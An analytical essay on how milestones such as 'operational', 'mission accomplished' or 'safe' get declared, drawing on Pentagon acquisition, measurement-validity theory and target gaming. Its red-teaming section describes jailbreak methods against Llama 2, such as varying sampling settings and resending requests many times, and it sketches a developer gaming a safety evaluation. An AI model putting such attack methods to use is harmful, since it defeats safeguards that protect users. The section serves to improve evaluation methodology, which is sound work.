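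OpenAI attaches conditions to the argument for early deployment. It wants the first deployment to be limited and monitored, with the ability to intervene, pause or roll back. Those conditions support a small trial more than a general launch, but giving society time to adapt requires many people to have the model. A developer that cites both learning from use and societal adaptation still has to decide which one a particular release is for.

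AI evaluators, like military testers, cannot reproduce everything users will do. But AI models differ from weapons in what can be done about a fault after release. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can withdraw it or change its safeguards for every user at once, which the Navy cannot do with a ship's hull. If a company instead publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them, and the company cannot recall the copies. A military can at least ground a faulty aircraft. "Release now and fix it later" is therefore more plausible for a hosted model than for most weapons, and least plausible for published weights.

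Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo the harm it has done, and the people harmed may never have used it. A military can brief a crew on a weapon's known faults, as Navy officials say they did with the Triton. An AI developer can warn its customers, but not everyone they might affect.

### A fast track with a vague entrance

The Pentagon has been trying early release for years through the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track that Congress created in 2016 legislation for programs that can finish within five years. One of its two paths, rapid fielding, is for putting proven technology into production. The other, rapid prototyping, requires a program to demonstrate a prototype under operational conditions and leave behind a "residual operational capability", meaning something troops can keep using.

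In July 2026 GAO reported on 23 of the most expensive programs then using the track. The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on them. GAO's main finding was that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the track between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4 on the nine-level scale engineers use to rate readiness. GAO generally counts a technology as mature from level 7, when a prototype has worked in an operational environment. Eight of those 18 programs are still on the track, and seven of them still have immature technology.

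The true picture may be worse, because 11 programs since 2018 have started without identifying their critical technologies, and nobody can rate a technology as immature until it has been listed. One of these programs, the Army's XM30 combat vehicle, entered the track in 2018 and identified its critical technologies only seven years later. Several of those technologies turned out to be immature.

The XM30 also shows that the five-year limit gives some programs more than five years after they join. For programs that joined before December 30, 2019, the five years start when the Pentagon first commits funds. For the XM30 that was 2021, three years after it joined.

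Pentagon policy makes it easy to justify putting immature technology on the track. It reserves the track for capabilities mature enough to prototype or field within five years and excludes programs "primarily focused on technology development". But it also allows programs to use the track to "accelerate capability maturation" before moving elsewhere. A manager with an unproven sensor could cite either passage. GAO called the language imprecise and recommended that programs start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

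What it means for a program to leave the fast track is hardly clearer than what it means to enter it. The Navy's Hypersonic Air-Launched Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare program, an effort to build a fast anti-ship missile, "completed" its time on the track earlier than planned, but it had delivered no capability, and GAO lists it as canceled elsewhere in its assessment. A program can also leave the track while still far from finished. The B-52 bomber's new engines moved on to the ordinary acquisition process, and the Air Force now expects an initial capability 14 years after the program entered the fast track.

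GAO's example of success is the F-15EX fighter, which entered the rapid fielding path with all its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The contrast supports GAO's view that mature technology makes speed possible, but doesn't prove it, because the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft the Air Force has flown for decades and so was an easier job from the start. A rule that admitted only such programs would probably improve the path's record partly by sending the hard ones elsewhere. GAO argues that the hard ones need a separate place to develop their technology, which the Pentagon has lacked.

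### How many drones is "mission accomplished"?

Replicator was meant to show that the Pentagon could move much faster than this. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it on August 28, 2023. The goal was to field drones and other uncrewed systems "at a scale of multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months, by August 2025 at the latest. The systems had to be cheap enough for commanders to risk losing them. Hicks wanted large numbers to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. Ukraine was by some estimates using as many as 10,000 drones a month.

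Aditi Kumar, a former deputy head of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office in charge, described the method at the Brookings event. The military services kept control of buying and were asked to do their usual work faster. Some money went to weapons already in production, such as the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles before striking its target. Other money went to new designs that might not be ready in time, and to software for controlling many drones at once. The Pentagon moved $300 million from other programs to Replicator, obtained another $200 million from Congress for fiscal 2024 and requested $500 million for fiscal 2025.

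Allen directed the first phase of Replicator until a couple of months before the deadline, and he gave the fullest public account of the result at the same event. By the time he left, the program had delivered hundreds of drones to troops and put "thousands more on contract", which were still being produced. "I count that as a win and sort of mission accomplished," he said.

Whether he was right depends on the verb.

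| If the goal was to have thousands... | What has to have happened | Position when Allen left | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted | The Pentagon has ordered them | Thousands | Yes |
| Delivered | Troops have received them | Hundreds | No |
| Fielded | Units have them and can use them | Hundreds at most | No |

Hicks had promised to field the systems. The Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?* explains that this can require more than delivery, because the services may have to change their training, organization and doctrine before a new technology is fully operational. Yet the same study relayed the Defense Innovation Unit's report that it was "on track to deliver the planned quantity" as of August 2025. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) described the original goal as to "procure" thousands of drones, which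 makes the contracts look much closer to success. Its headline also left out Allen's "sort of". The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), citing the Brookings event, concluded that the Pentagon had intended to field thousands and had fielded only hundreds.

The last reading is the right one because it uses the verb in the original promise. The exact shortfall is unknown, since Allen's figures predate the deadline and the Pentagon has published none of its own. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* reports that when reporters asked in September 2025, a defense official declined to say more about the program's status than that there had been a "successful transition of proven Replicator capabilities" to their users, which could involve any number of drones.

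Replicator's scope was also loosely defined. Kumar said the Defense Innovation Unit had put some of its growing budget into autonomous systems, some "officially part of that Replicator umbrella" and some outside it. To check the total, an outsider would need to know which drones to count as well as how many there were.

Some members of Congress told the Pentagon that they were struggling to learn about the program and asked for briefings on its systems and how the military would use them. The Pentagon withheld many details on security grounds, which is reasonable for a program aimed at China. But the Congressional Research Service warned that a lack of information "either in the classified or unclassified realms" could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had properly analyzed the program's capabilities and costs. The need to keep details from the public doesn't explain a lack of information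 in classified briefings. The research service noted that Congress could require regular reports or ask GAO for a review.

Replicator was still a better program than its missed target suggests. Hundreds of drones in about two years is fast by Pentagon standards, and Allen's best story is a good argument for early release. An Army brigade commander took over a unit with no modern drones. A year later the brigade had several types through Replicator, and in exercises the commander found they were among its most lethal weapons. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing, which they could hardly have done without having the drones. This is a former director's account of one brigade, and an exercise is easier than a war.

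None of this required making the goal vague. "We promised thousands, fielded hundreds, and have learned a great deal from them" would have been accurate and still favorable to the program.

### The auditors' own version of starting small

GAO's auditors also want the Pentagon to release systems early and improve them. GAO studied 14 leading companies that develop products in short cycles of design, testing and production, and has urged the Pentagon to copy them. Its criticism of the ordinary process sounds much like Hegseth's. GAO says weapons programs "fail slow", spending years and billions of dollars before anyone admits they will not work. The Space Force canceled a control system for GPS satellites in April 2026, after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion in spending.

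GAO's alternative centers on the minimum viable product, the smallest set of capabilities that users would find valuable and that the developer can put in the field. Developers add to it in later versions. If a technology isn't ready, they drop it from the first version rather than delay the rest. The companies GAO studied review the case for each product at least every six months, and they hold back most of their money until they have validated a design for the first version.

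A "minimum" first version can do fewer things, but the things it does still have to work. The Army's augmented-reality headset program produced nearly 10,000 units of its first two versions. Both versions fell short of soldiers' needs, and the headsets are going into storage, though some may be used for testing. A smaller first batch could have revealed the same problems at a fraction of the cost.

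Of the 48 weapons programs GAO examined for its July 2026 assessment, only 16 were building or planning a minimum viable product with all the elements GAO recommends, and 10 more had some of them. The figures on user feedback show how a loose question can make programs look better. Forty-five of the 48 said they used such feedback or planned to, but only 13 had, or planned to have, a formal agreement committing users to take part throughout development.

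GAO's position on testing is also closer to the reformers' than one might expect of an auditor. In its December 2025 report, GAO criticized leaving tests until late in a program, when they can reveal faults but do little to speed up the work. It wants testers to help plan a program from the beginning, test repeatedly as the design develops, and combine developmental and operational testing. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

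Hegseth blames delays on excessive testing. GAO compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine" because programs often start with unrealistic plans and tests reveal the problem. If GAO is right, cutting tests would mean that faults are found in the field instead, and the weapons would not be ready any sooner. Both explanations can be true of different programs. GAO drafted its report before the November reform, so it did not assess the reform's likely effects.

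### What must be true at the first release

The remaining disagreement is about what a system must be able to do when its first users receive it. GAO would let a program drop some capabilities but wants each remaining one to work, using mature technology that the developer has tried with users in realistic conditions. Under Hegseth's reform, a system should be reasonably effective by a fixed date, and officials decide what to give up. Hegseth also spoke of delivering capabilities "on mature technologies", so the two positions may differ little in practice. But an official under pressure to meet a date could deliver a system whose main function is unproven and still satisfy the reform, though not GAO.

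The Triton is an example of how GAO's rule could work without delaying deployment. The Navy could have declared only the drone's imagery collection operational in 2023, set a separate milestone for signals intelligence, and kept the EP-3E until the drone met that milestone. The fleet would have had the same drones on the same day, and Congress would have known what the drones could not yet do.

The best choice also depends on how expensive mistakes are to fix. A commander can reasonably accept faults in a few hundred cheap drones in exchange for early experience, because replacing them is affordable. Rebuilding part of an aircraft carrier is not affordable, and a flaw in the first carrier may already be in the second. The same 85% standard could therefore be sensible for drones but reckless for carriers.

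OpenAI's conditions for iterative deployment are limited access, close monitoring and the power to pause. These concern the company's control over the model more than the model's performance. A model whose behavior is still partly unknown could therefore meet them, provided the company notices what the model is doing and can stop it in time.

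## The measurement theorists' case for validating a milestone

Declaring a milestone is a kind of measurement. Someone applies a rule to a system, gets a yes or no, and reports the answer as a fact about a property such as safety or readiness. The auditors want programs to write down the rule in advance and outsiders to check the result. Measurement theorists would still ask for evidence that systems that satisfy the rule tend to have the property.

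A rule can be clear without any evidence that it measures what it is meant to. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example, in which evaluators define an undesirable answer from an AI model as one containing the word "hibiscus". Any two people would count the same answers, but the count would have nothing to do with safety, a flaw that is seldom so obvious in real milestones.

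### When the test is the definition

The physicist Percy Bridgman held that a concept means only the procedure for measuring it, or, as he wrote in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), "the concept is synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". He had a practical reason to worry about this, because his laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge broke down at those pressures (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009). In his view, the length of a house is the number of times a measuring rod fits along it. Nobody can lay rods to a star, so astronomers use light instead, and strictly speaking their "length" is a different concept that needs its own name.

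This doctrine, called operationalism, appeals to people tired of vague milestones because it leaves little to interpret. Requiring separate names would also have helped Congress. On Bridgman's view, two weapons programs that declare IOC by different tests have reached different milestones and should not report them under one name.

By the middle of the century most philosophers had turned against operationalism. One reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a test which defines its own concept is automatically valid, so nobody can ask whether it is a good test. Critics who say a ship wasn't operational if it broke down on its first deployment mean more by the word than that repairs are finished. If "operational" just meant that the lead ship had finished its repairs, those critics would be misunderstanding the word. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that equating meanings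 with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that a new concept for every procedure would break science into endless fragments.

Later psychologists kept using operational definitions but stopped claiming that such a definition captures a concept's whole meaning. They then needed another way to tell a good test from a bad one.

### Evidence when no single outcome settles the matter

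Some psychologists had defined an animal's hunger as the time since its last meal. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, pointed out that this ignores, among other things, how much energy the animal has used since. They distinguished four kinds of validity, which carry over to AI fairly directly:

- Predictive validity is how well a result forecasts a later outcome. A safety test would have it if models that scored badly went on to cause more incidents.
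- Concurrent validity is agreement with another measure taken at about the same time, such as an expert review that a cheap automated test might replace.
- Content validity is how well the items sample the domain. For a test of refusals, the domain might be all the harmful requests that people make.
- Construct validity matters when nobody accepts any one outcome or list of items as a full definition of the property.

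A measure of safety usually needs construct validation, because even a good record of incidents would not define safety. A dangerous model can go a year without an incident because nobody happened to misuse it.

Cronbach and Meehl explain how to build the evidence with a hypothetical test proposed as a measure of proneness to anxiety. Students' scores correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). But the test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failing. Scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45) and with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a student's thinking (0.55). If the test measured ambition, one would expect scores to correlate with career aims and social class too, but they hardly do. The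 researchers keep the anxiety interpretation because it fits all of these results.

Measurement theorists call the web of expected relations around a construct a nomological network. The network for "operational" might include the predictions that ordinary crews complete their missions, that the ships seldom break down at sea and that independent testers pass them. Each time a class of ships meets the Navy's rule and these predictions come true, the rule gains some support. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the rule, the theory behind the prediction or the way somebody checked it.

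Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." GPT-5.5's score on OpenAI's bugs could therefore be good evidence about debugging but poor evidence about research ability. They also argue that if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, the test remains a valid measure of intellectual ability, but if only the scores rise, its validity is poor. A developer that trains a model to refuse the kinds of request in a safety test can check whether the improvement extends beyond the test by trying other kinds of request.

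### What people do with the result

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick extended validity from the interpretation of a score to the actions people take because of it. The two main threats to validity are construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out part of the property it is meant to measure, and construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than that property affects the result. The Navy's repair-period rule has both problems. It leaves out whether a crew can fight with the ship, and a strike at the shipyard would delay the milestone without making the ship less capable.

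Messick also treats the consequences of using a measure, including unintended ones, as evidence about its validity. A bad consequence counts against validity when it comes from a defect in the measure. For example, a developer might lose a year of sales because a test counts long answers as harmful and so finds a safe model dangerous. An accurate test that found a dangerous model could cause the same loss without being any less valid, though society would still have to decide whether the loss was worth it.

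On this view, how much evidence a milestone needs depends on the decisions that follow from it. The Triton declaration needed stronger evidence than one that only let crews begin training, because the EP-3E's retirement depended on it. Messick's *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979) treats whether a test measures what it should as a scientific question, and whether to use it for a given purpose as an ethical one.

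### From "operational" to a date

*Measurement Validity*, by the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), divides the measurement of concepts such as democracy into four levels, which also help locate where a milestone goes wrong. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition chosen from those meanings. An indicator is the observable rule that stands in for the definition, and a score is the result of applying the rule to a case. The table applies these levels to the Navy's repair-period rule.

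| Level | In this case | What has been lost since the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | "Operational", in all its senses: ready to sail, fight, survive and keep working | |
| Systematized concept | Some units have the ships and can employ and maintain them | How well the ships must perform, and against which enemy |
| Indicator | The lead ship finishes its repair period | Employing and maintaining the ships; every ship after the first |
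| Score | "Yes", with a date | Which faults remain, and how serious they are |

Some loss between the first two levels is unavoidable, because people mean different things by "operational" and somebody has to choose one meaning. Adcock and Collier add that ordinary usage limits the choice, so a definition far outside it will mislead people. The serious loss here is between the official definition, which is about employing and maintaining the ships, and the indicator, which measures neither.

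The rule is precise because a repair period has an end date. It is also reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree. Two officials with the same shipyard records would write down the same date. Yet by 2017, three ship classes had met the rule and been through operational testing, and testers at first found two of them unsuitable. Three classes are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that meeting the rule doesn't guarantee that a class is suitable.

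The Navy could fix the milestone by changing either the rule or the name. If it kept the rule, "Lead ship repairs complete" would be a valid reading of the same evidence.

An AI evaluation can also be reliable without being valid. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of benchmarks for AI agents in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. An automatic scorer could award those passes every time, but Caban points out that agreement on a distorted signal doesn't remove the distortion. Of 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban examined, 26 didn't even report a measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so they may not be typical.

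### When can two attack success rates be compared?

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied these ideas to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Caban says they showed that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than what they are supposed to. In 2025 Wallach and a larger group argued that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem, and adapted Adcock and Collier's four levels to it. Wallach and five other Microsoft researchers also wrote *Comparison requires valid measurement*, which uses the levels to examine a number that developers and researchers often quote.

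In red teaming, testers attack a model to draw out behavior its developer wants to prevent, and the attack success rate is roughly the share of attacks that work. People cite these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard helped. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such comparisons. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second is that each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

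They found this kind of mismatch in a well-known 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which introduced a way to break a model's safeguards by varying the settings that control how randomly it chooses words. Against a version of Meta's Llama 2, the method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for a rival method that adds a computer-generated string of text to each request. But Huang and colleagues sampled 392 answers per request, eight at each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the rival method got a single answer per request.

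The chance of getting a harmful answer depends heavily on the number of tries. If a request gets one only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The new method may still be better, but the 89% and 31% figures measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival method 392 tries as well, using the strings it produced along the way.

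They also ran the attack themselves on two Llama 2 models, taking 49 answers to each of 100 requests at every setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. Most of the method's apparent power therefore came from trying repeatedly.

Repeating a request worked nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. In a comparison of 17 attack methods, Chu and colleagues had reported that 31% of their harmful requests worked on the smaller Llama 2 model in one try, with no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each, with the model's outputs set to be very random, and 83% worked at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%. The two teams used different judges to decide what counted as harmful, so the figures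 aren't strictly comparable. Still, a developer whose milestone was "attack success below 50%" could have passed or failed with this model depending on the number of tries, which the milestone didn't specify. The right number depends on the threat, since a determined attacker can keep asking and an ordinary user probably won't.

Even when models get the same number of tries, a rate can be a bad measurement if some of the requests are harmless, because a model shouldn't look less safe for answering those helpfully. Chu and colleagues wrote requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of ten requests about political activities, one would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

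The judge, which is often another AI model, can also distort the result. Suppose that attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and that the judge is right about 80% of the answers from both. The reported rates can still come out at 60% and 46%. If α is the true success rate, then on average

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α).

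Both systems have a true success rate of 50%, so they are equally safe, but the judge's errors make one look clearly worse. For one system, the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. For the other, the shares are 76% and 16%, which gives 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46.

That example is hypothetical, but real judges can disagree about which model is safer. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored one attack with two judges. The attack worked on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge, which reverses the ranking.

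These models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators define what they are measuring, check that complying with each test request would be harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. They don't object to red teaming that only looks for weaknesses. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was useful to know about even without a comparison of rates.

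### How many "finished" systems are unsafe?

The same arithmetic shows how much harm an invalid milestone can do. The numbers here are invented. Suppose 30 of 100 AI systems are unsafe, and a milestone rule passes 95% of the safe ones.

| | Safe systems passed | Unsafe systems passed | Unsafe share of those declared done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule passes 80% of unsafe systems | 66.5 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 24 ÷ 90.5, about 27% |
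| Rule passes 10% of unsafe systems | 66.5 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 3 ÷ 69.5, about 4% |
| Rule passes 80%, but only 5 systems are unsafe | 90.25 of 95 | 4 of 5 | 4 ÷ 94.25, about 4% |

A system picked at random has a 30% chance of being unsafe. Among systems that pass the first rule, the chance is still 27%, so the rule is nearly useless. Among systems that pass the second, it is 4%. Both rules could be worded equally exactly, so a reader couldn't tell from the text which is better. To learn whether a rule passes 80% or 10% of unsafe systems, someone has to find out by other means which systems are unsafe and compare that with the rule's results.

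A good track record isn't enough either. In the last row the weak rule also ends up with 4%, because few systems were unsafe to begin with. If developers later build more dangerous systems, the rule will let most of them through.

A stricter rule would probably also hold back more safe systems. If the second rule passed only 60% of the safe systems, it would delay 28 of them, and 3 of the 45 systems declared done, or about 7%, would be unsafe. The theory shows this trade-off, but it doesn't determine how many safe systems are worth delaying to prevent one dangerous release.

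### Is validation too slow?

Validation is slow even in psychology, where researchers have worked on it for decades. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a model may be gone before the test meant for it has a convincing record.

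The theorists can reply that a little validation is better than none. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, calls validity "a matter of degree, not all or none". Some methods also take less work than a full study. The economists Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution*, describe how researchers can check a random sample of an AI model's classifications and use the errors they find to correct conclusions about the whole set, even if the model is badly biased. Red teamers could do the same with their judges by having experts review a sample of verdicts for each model.

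This answers only part of the objection. Checking a sample can show that the judge misapplies the definition of harm, but not that the definition itself is bad. Dell and Rambachan treat that as a separate problem. They think AI can draft many definitions with little effort but can't identify which one fits the researcher's question. A benchmark that was valid for one model also stops being valid for the next if the developer includes its questions in the new model's training data.

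### Can anyone validate a test of something experts dispute?

Experts disagree about what safety means, and refusing harmful requests is only one possible meaning. Newton and Shaw (2015) point out in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word 'validity'* that specialists can't even agree on how to use "validity". Cronbach and Meehl admit that disagreement over what a term means is a real obstacle. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test works may convince the first that it doesn't.

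Adcock and Collier recommend separating disputes about what a concept means from disputes about how well it is measured. If a developer writes down one definition of safety and tests against it, people who reject the definition can still learn whether the test measures what the developer said it would.

Someone still has to choose the definition, and a developer has an incentive to choose one its model can meet. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes consulting the people who will use a system or live with its effects. In its example, a railway operator is considering an AI tool for screening job applicants. One concern, that the tool might shift liability onto frontline workers, becomes a construct called "accountability", which evaluators must link to something they can observe. The paper doesn't test whether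 this method leads to better decisions, but wider consultation would at least make it harder for a developer to leave out an inconvenient part of safety.

### What about a regulator that needs a date?

A law has to say when a duty begins, and a company has to know whether it may release its product on a given day. "When the evidence converges" is too vague for either purpose. Cronbach and Meehl seem to offer little help, since they say that nobody should base "terminal decisions" on a test until the evidence for it has been gathered. Waiting also has drawbacks, as the advocates of fast release point out.

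Messick is more accommodating when some evidence is unobtainable, asking for "a compelling argument that the available evidence justifies the test interpretation and use". A regulator could meet that standard by setting a date and a rule, publishing the reasons for trusting the rule, and listing what nobody has yet checked. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) hopes for licensing thresholds based on validated measures, similar to the safety standards of other industries. Such thresholds would be better if the measures existed.

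How much validation a regulator should require depends largely on whether the decision can be reversed. A regulator could reasonably accept a weakly validated test for a model that its developer hosts and can withdraw, and demand much more before the developer publishes the weights. The regulator could also word the milestone so that it claims no more than the regulator knows. For example, "the developer completed these tests by March 1" gives a company the date it needs without claiming that the model was safe on that date, which the tests may not support.

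## The view that any rewarded target will be gamed

A test that works well when little depends on the result can stop working once people's money or jobs depend on it. Researchers who study gaming expect this of nearly every rewarded target. They think clear wording and evidence of validity help only until the people under pressure find an easier way to meet the target than doing the work it is meant to measure.

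### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Three authors supplied the best-known statements of this view, and their claims differ in strength.

In the early 1970s, central banks set targets for the amount of money in the economy because it had moved predictably with other economic quantities. According to Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 might have weakened such relationships anyway, but the worst breakdowns came in the measures that central banks had targeted (*goodharts law*, 2018, a blog repost of Goodhart's account). At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart joked in passing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control.

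Goodhart's law can hold even when nobody cheats. For example, ring sales may predict marriages, but if a government restricted ring sales, couples would marry without rings.

Donald Campbell, a psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programs, argued more broadly in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, when cities judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved, burglars could reportedly get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed.

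Campbell's clearest case was a school experiment in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a better score on that test, in effect using Bridgman's operationalism as an excuse.

Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal and noted that a few numbers, such as the US census and the cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune.

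The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about the auditing of British universities, and one of its examples is the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less the grade distinguishes one student from another. The motives for gaming a measure can be ordinary. *When university metrics backfire*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, describes academics who fit their research topics to what they think journals want, some of them to survive in a demanding system.

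"Ceases" is stronger than Goodhart's "tend" or Campbell's "the more". Under their wording, a target can keep some of its value while people game it.

### Why a reward for one task takes effort from another

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how a reward can do damage even when everyone reports honestly. They considered an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

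In a simplified version with two tasks, the worker chooses the efforts t₁ and t₂ that maximize

a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the rewards for each unit of effort on the two tasks, and C is the burden of working, which depends only on total effort. An hour is equally burdensome on either task, so the worker spends every hour on the one with the higher reward. If the employer can't measure the second task, a₂ is zero, and any reward for the first task leads the worker to put all their effort into it.

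Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary will work 40 hours a week and divide the time as the school asks. A bonus for test scores might raise the total to 45 hours, but the teacher would spend all 45 on test skills. A school that also values skills the tests don't measure could do better without the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when one task is easy to measure and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

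Real teachers care about more than pay, so one would expect them to put less effort into the unmeasured task rather than abandon it. This would still differ from cheating, because an auditor who checked every test score would find nothing wrong.

### When did the training end?

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded more than 620 local centers that trained disadvantaged Americans for work. Ideally, the Department of Labor would have rewarded centers for how much they raised trainees' earnings, but that requires estimating what each person would have earned without training. An experiment to estimate this at 16 centers took seven years and reportedly cost more than $21 million.

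The department settled for a cheaper measure, the share of trainees who had a job on the day the center officially closed their case. Centers that beat their standard for the year received extra money. But training had no natural last day, and under an earlier program some centers had kept people enrolled for two or three years after last contact. The new rule therefore required centers to close a case after 90 days without training services.

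*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that, on average, centers used those 90 days in the way that maximized their reported employment rate. They closed a case at once if the trainee had a job when training ended. Otherwise, they waited until the trainee started a job, or until the last permitted day if the trainee didn't find one. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003), which summarizes this work, estimates that the rate would have been about 20 percent lower if centers had closed every case on the day training ended.

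(The summary came out first because the study was still awaiting publication.)

Courty and Marschke give reasons to doubt that staff kept cases open simply to go on helping people find work. Centers usually reached the end of the year with a stock of unemployed trainees whose cases they could close before or after the deadline. Centers that were far above their standard, or too far below it to catch up, tended to close these cases before the deadline, since the bad results could no longer change that year's award. The centers that timed cases most aggressively also showed the smallest gains in trainees' earnings. Courty and Marschke infer that managing the timing took resources from training, although bad management could also explain both the gaming and the weaker training.

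In 1990 the department began to phase in measures of whether trainees were working three months after their cases closed. Courty and Marschke surveyed managers at 13 centers about the change. Nine of the 11 who answered this part said staff had begun to monitor former trainees during those three months. Some centers offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and staff pressed employers to keep trainees on until the third month, after which all contact stopped.

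Each revision probably reduced the gaming. Centers could at first hide failures for years, then for only 90 days, and later they had to keep people in work for three months. But managers knew the daily work better than the officials who wrote the rules, so the officials learned of each loophole only after someone had used it.

### Targets and terror

In 2001 the English National Health Service (NHS) began publishing yearly star ratings for hospital organizations, and later for ambulance services and others. Each rating combined about 50 targets, a few of which counted most. Managers with poor results faced public embarrassment and a higher risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this system "targets and terror" and assessed it using official statistics, audits and inspections.

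The reported gains were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Since 1996, ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40%. After the target began to count heavily toward their star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

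Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but no star ratings. In March 2003 England reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Bevan and Hood point out that a report of success fits four situations. All the work may be going well, or the measured work may be going well at the expense of the rest. Staff may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or the figures may be false. Nobody systematically audited the data, so the government could not tell which situation applied. Spot checks at 41 hospital organizations found errors in at least one indicator at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

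Inspectors also found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. A graph of accurately recorded times should decline fairly smoothly, but some services had a spike at eight minutes. Recording a late ambulance as punctual is false reporting rather than gaming as defined here, because the ambulance didn't meet the target.

### Four kinds of gaming

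The two studies show four ways to meet a target's wording without achieving its purpose. The AI counterparts below are analogies, not reports of anything a developer has done.

The training centers moved the date. Some English hospitals instead started the clock later by leaving patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed those ambulances' next calls. An AI developer could keep a safety evaluation "in progress" while its model was failing, then declare the evaluation complete on the first day the model passed.

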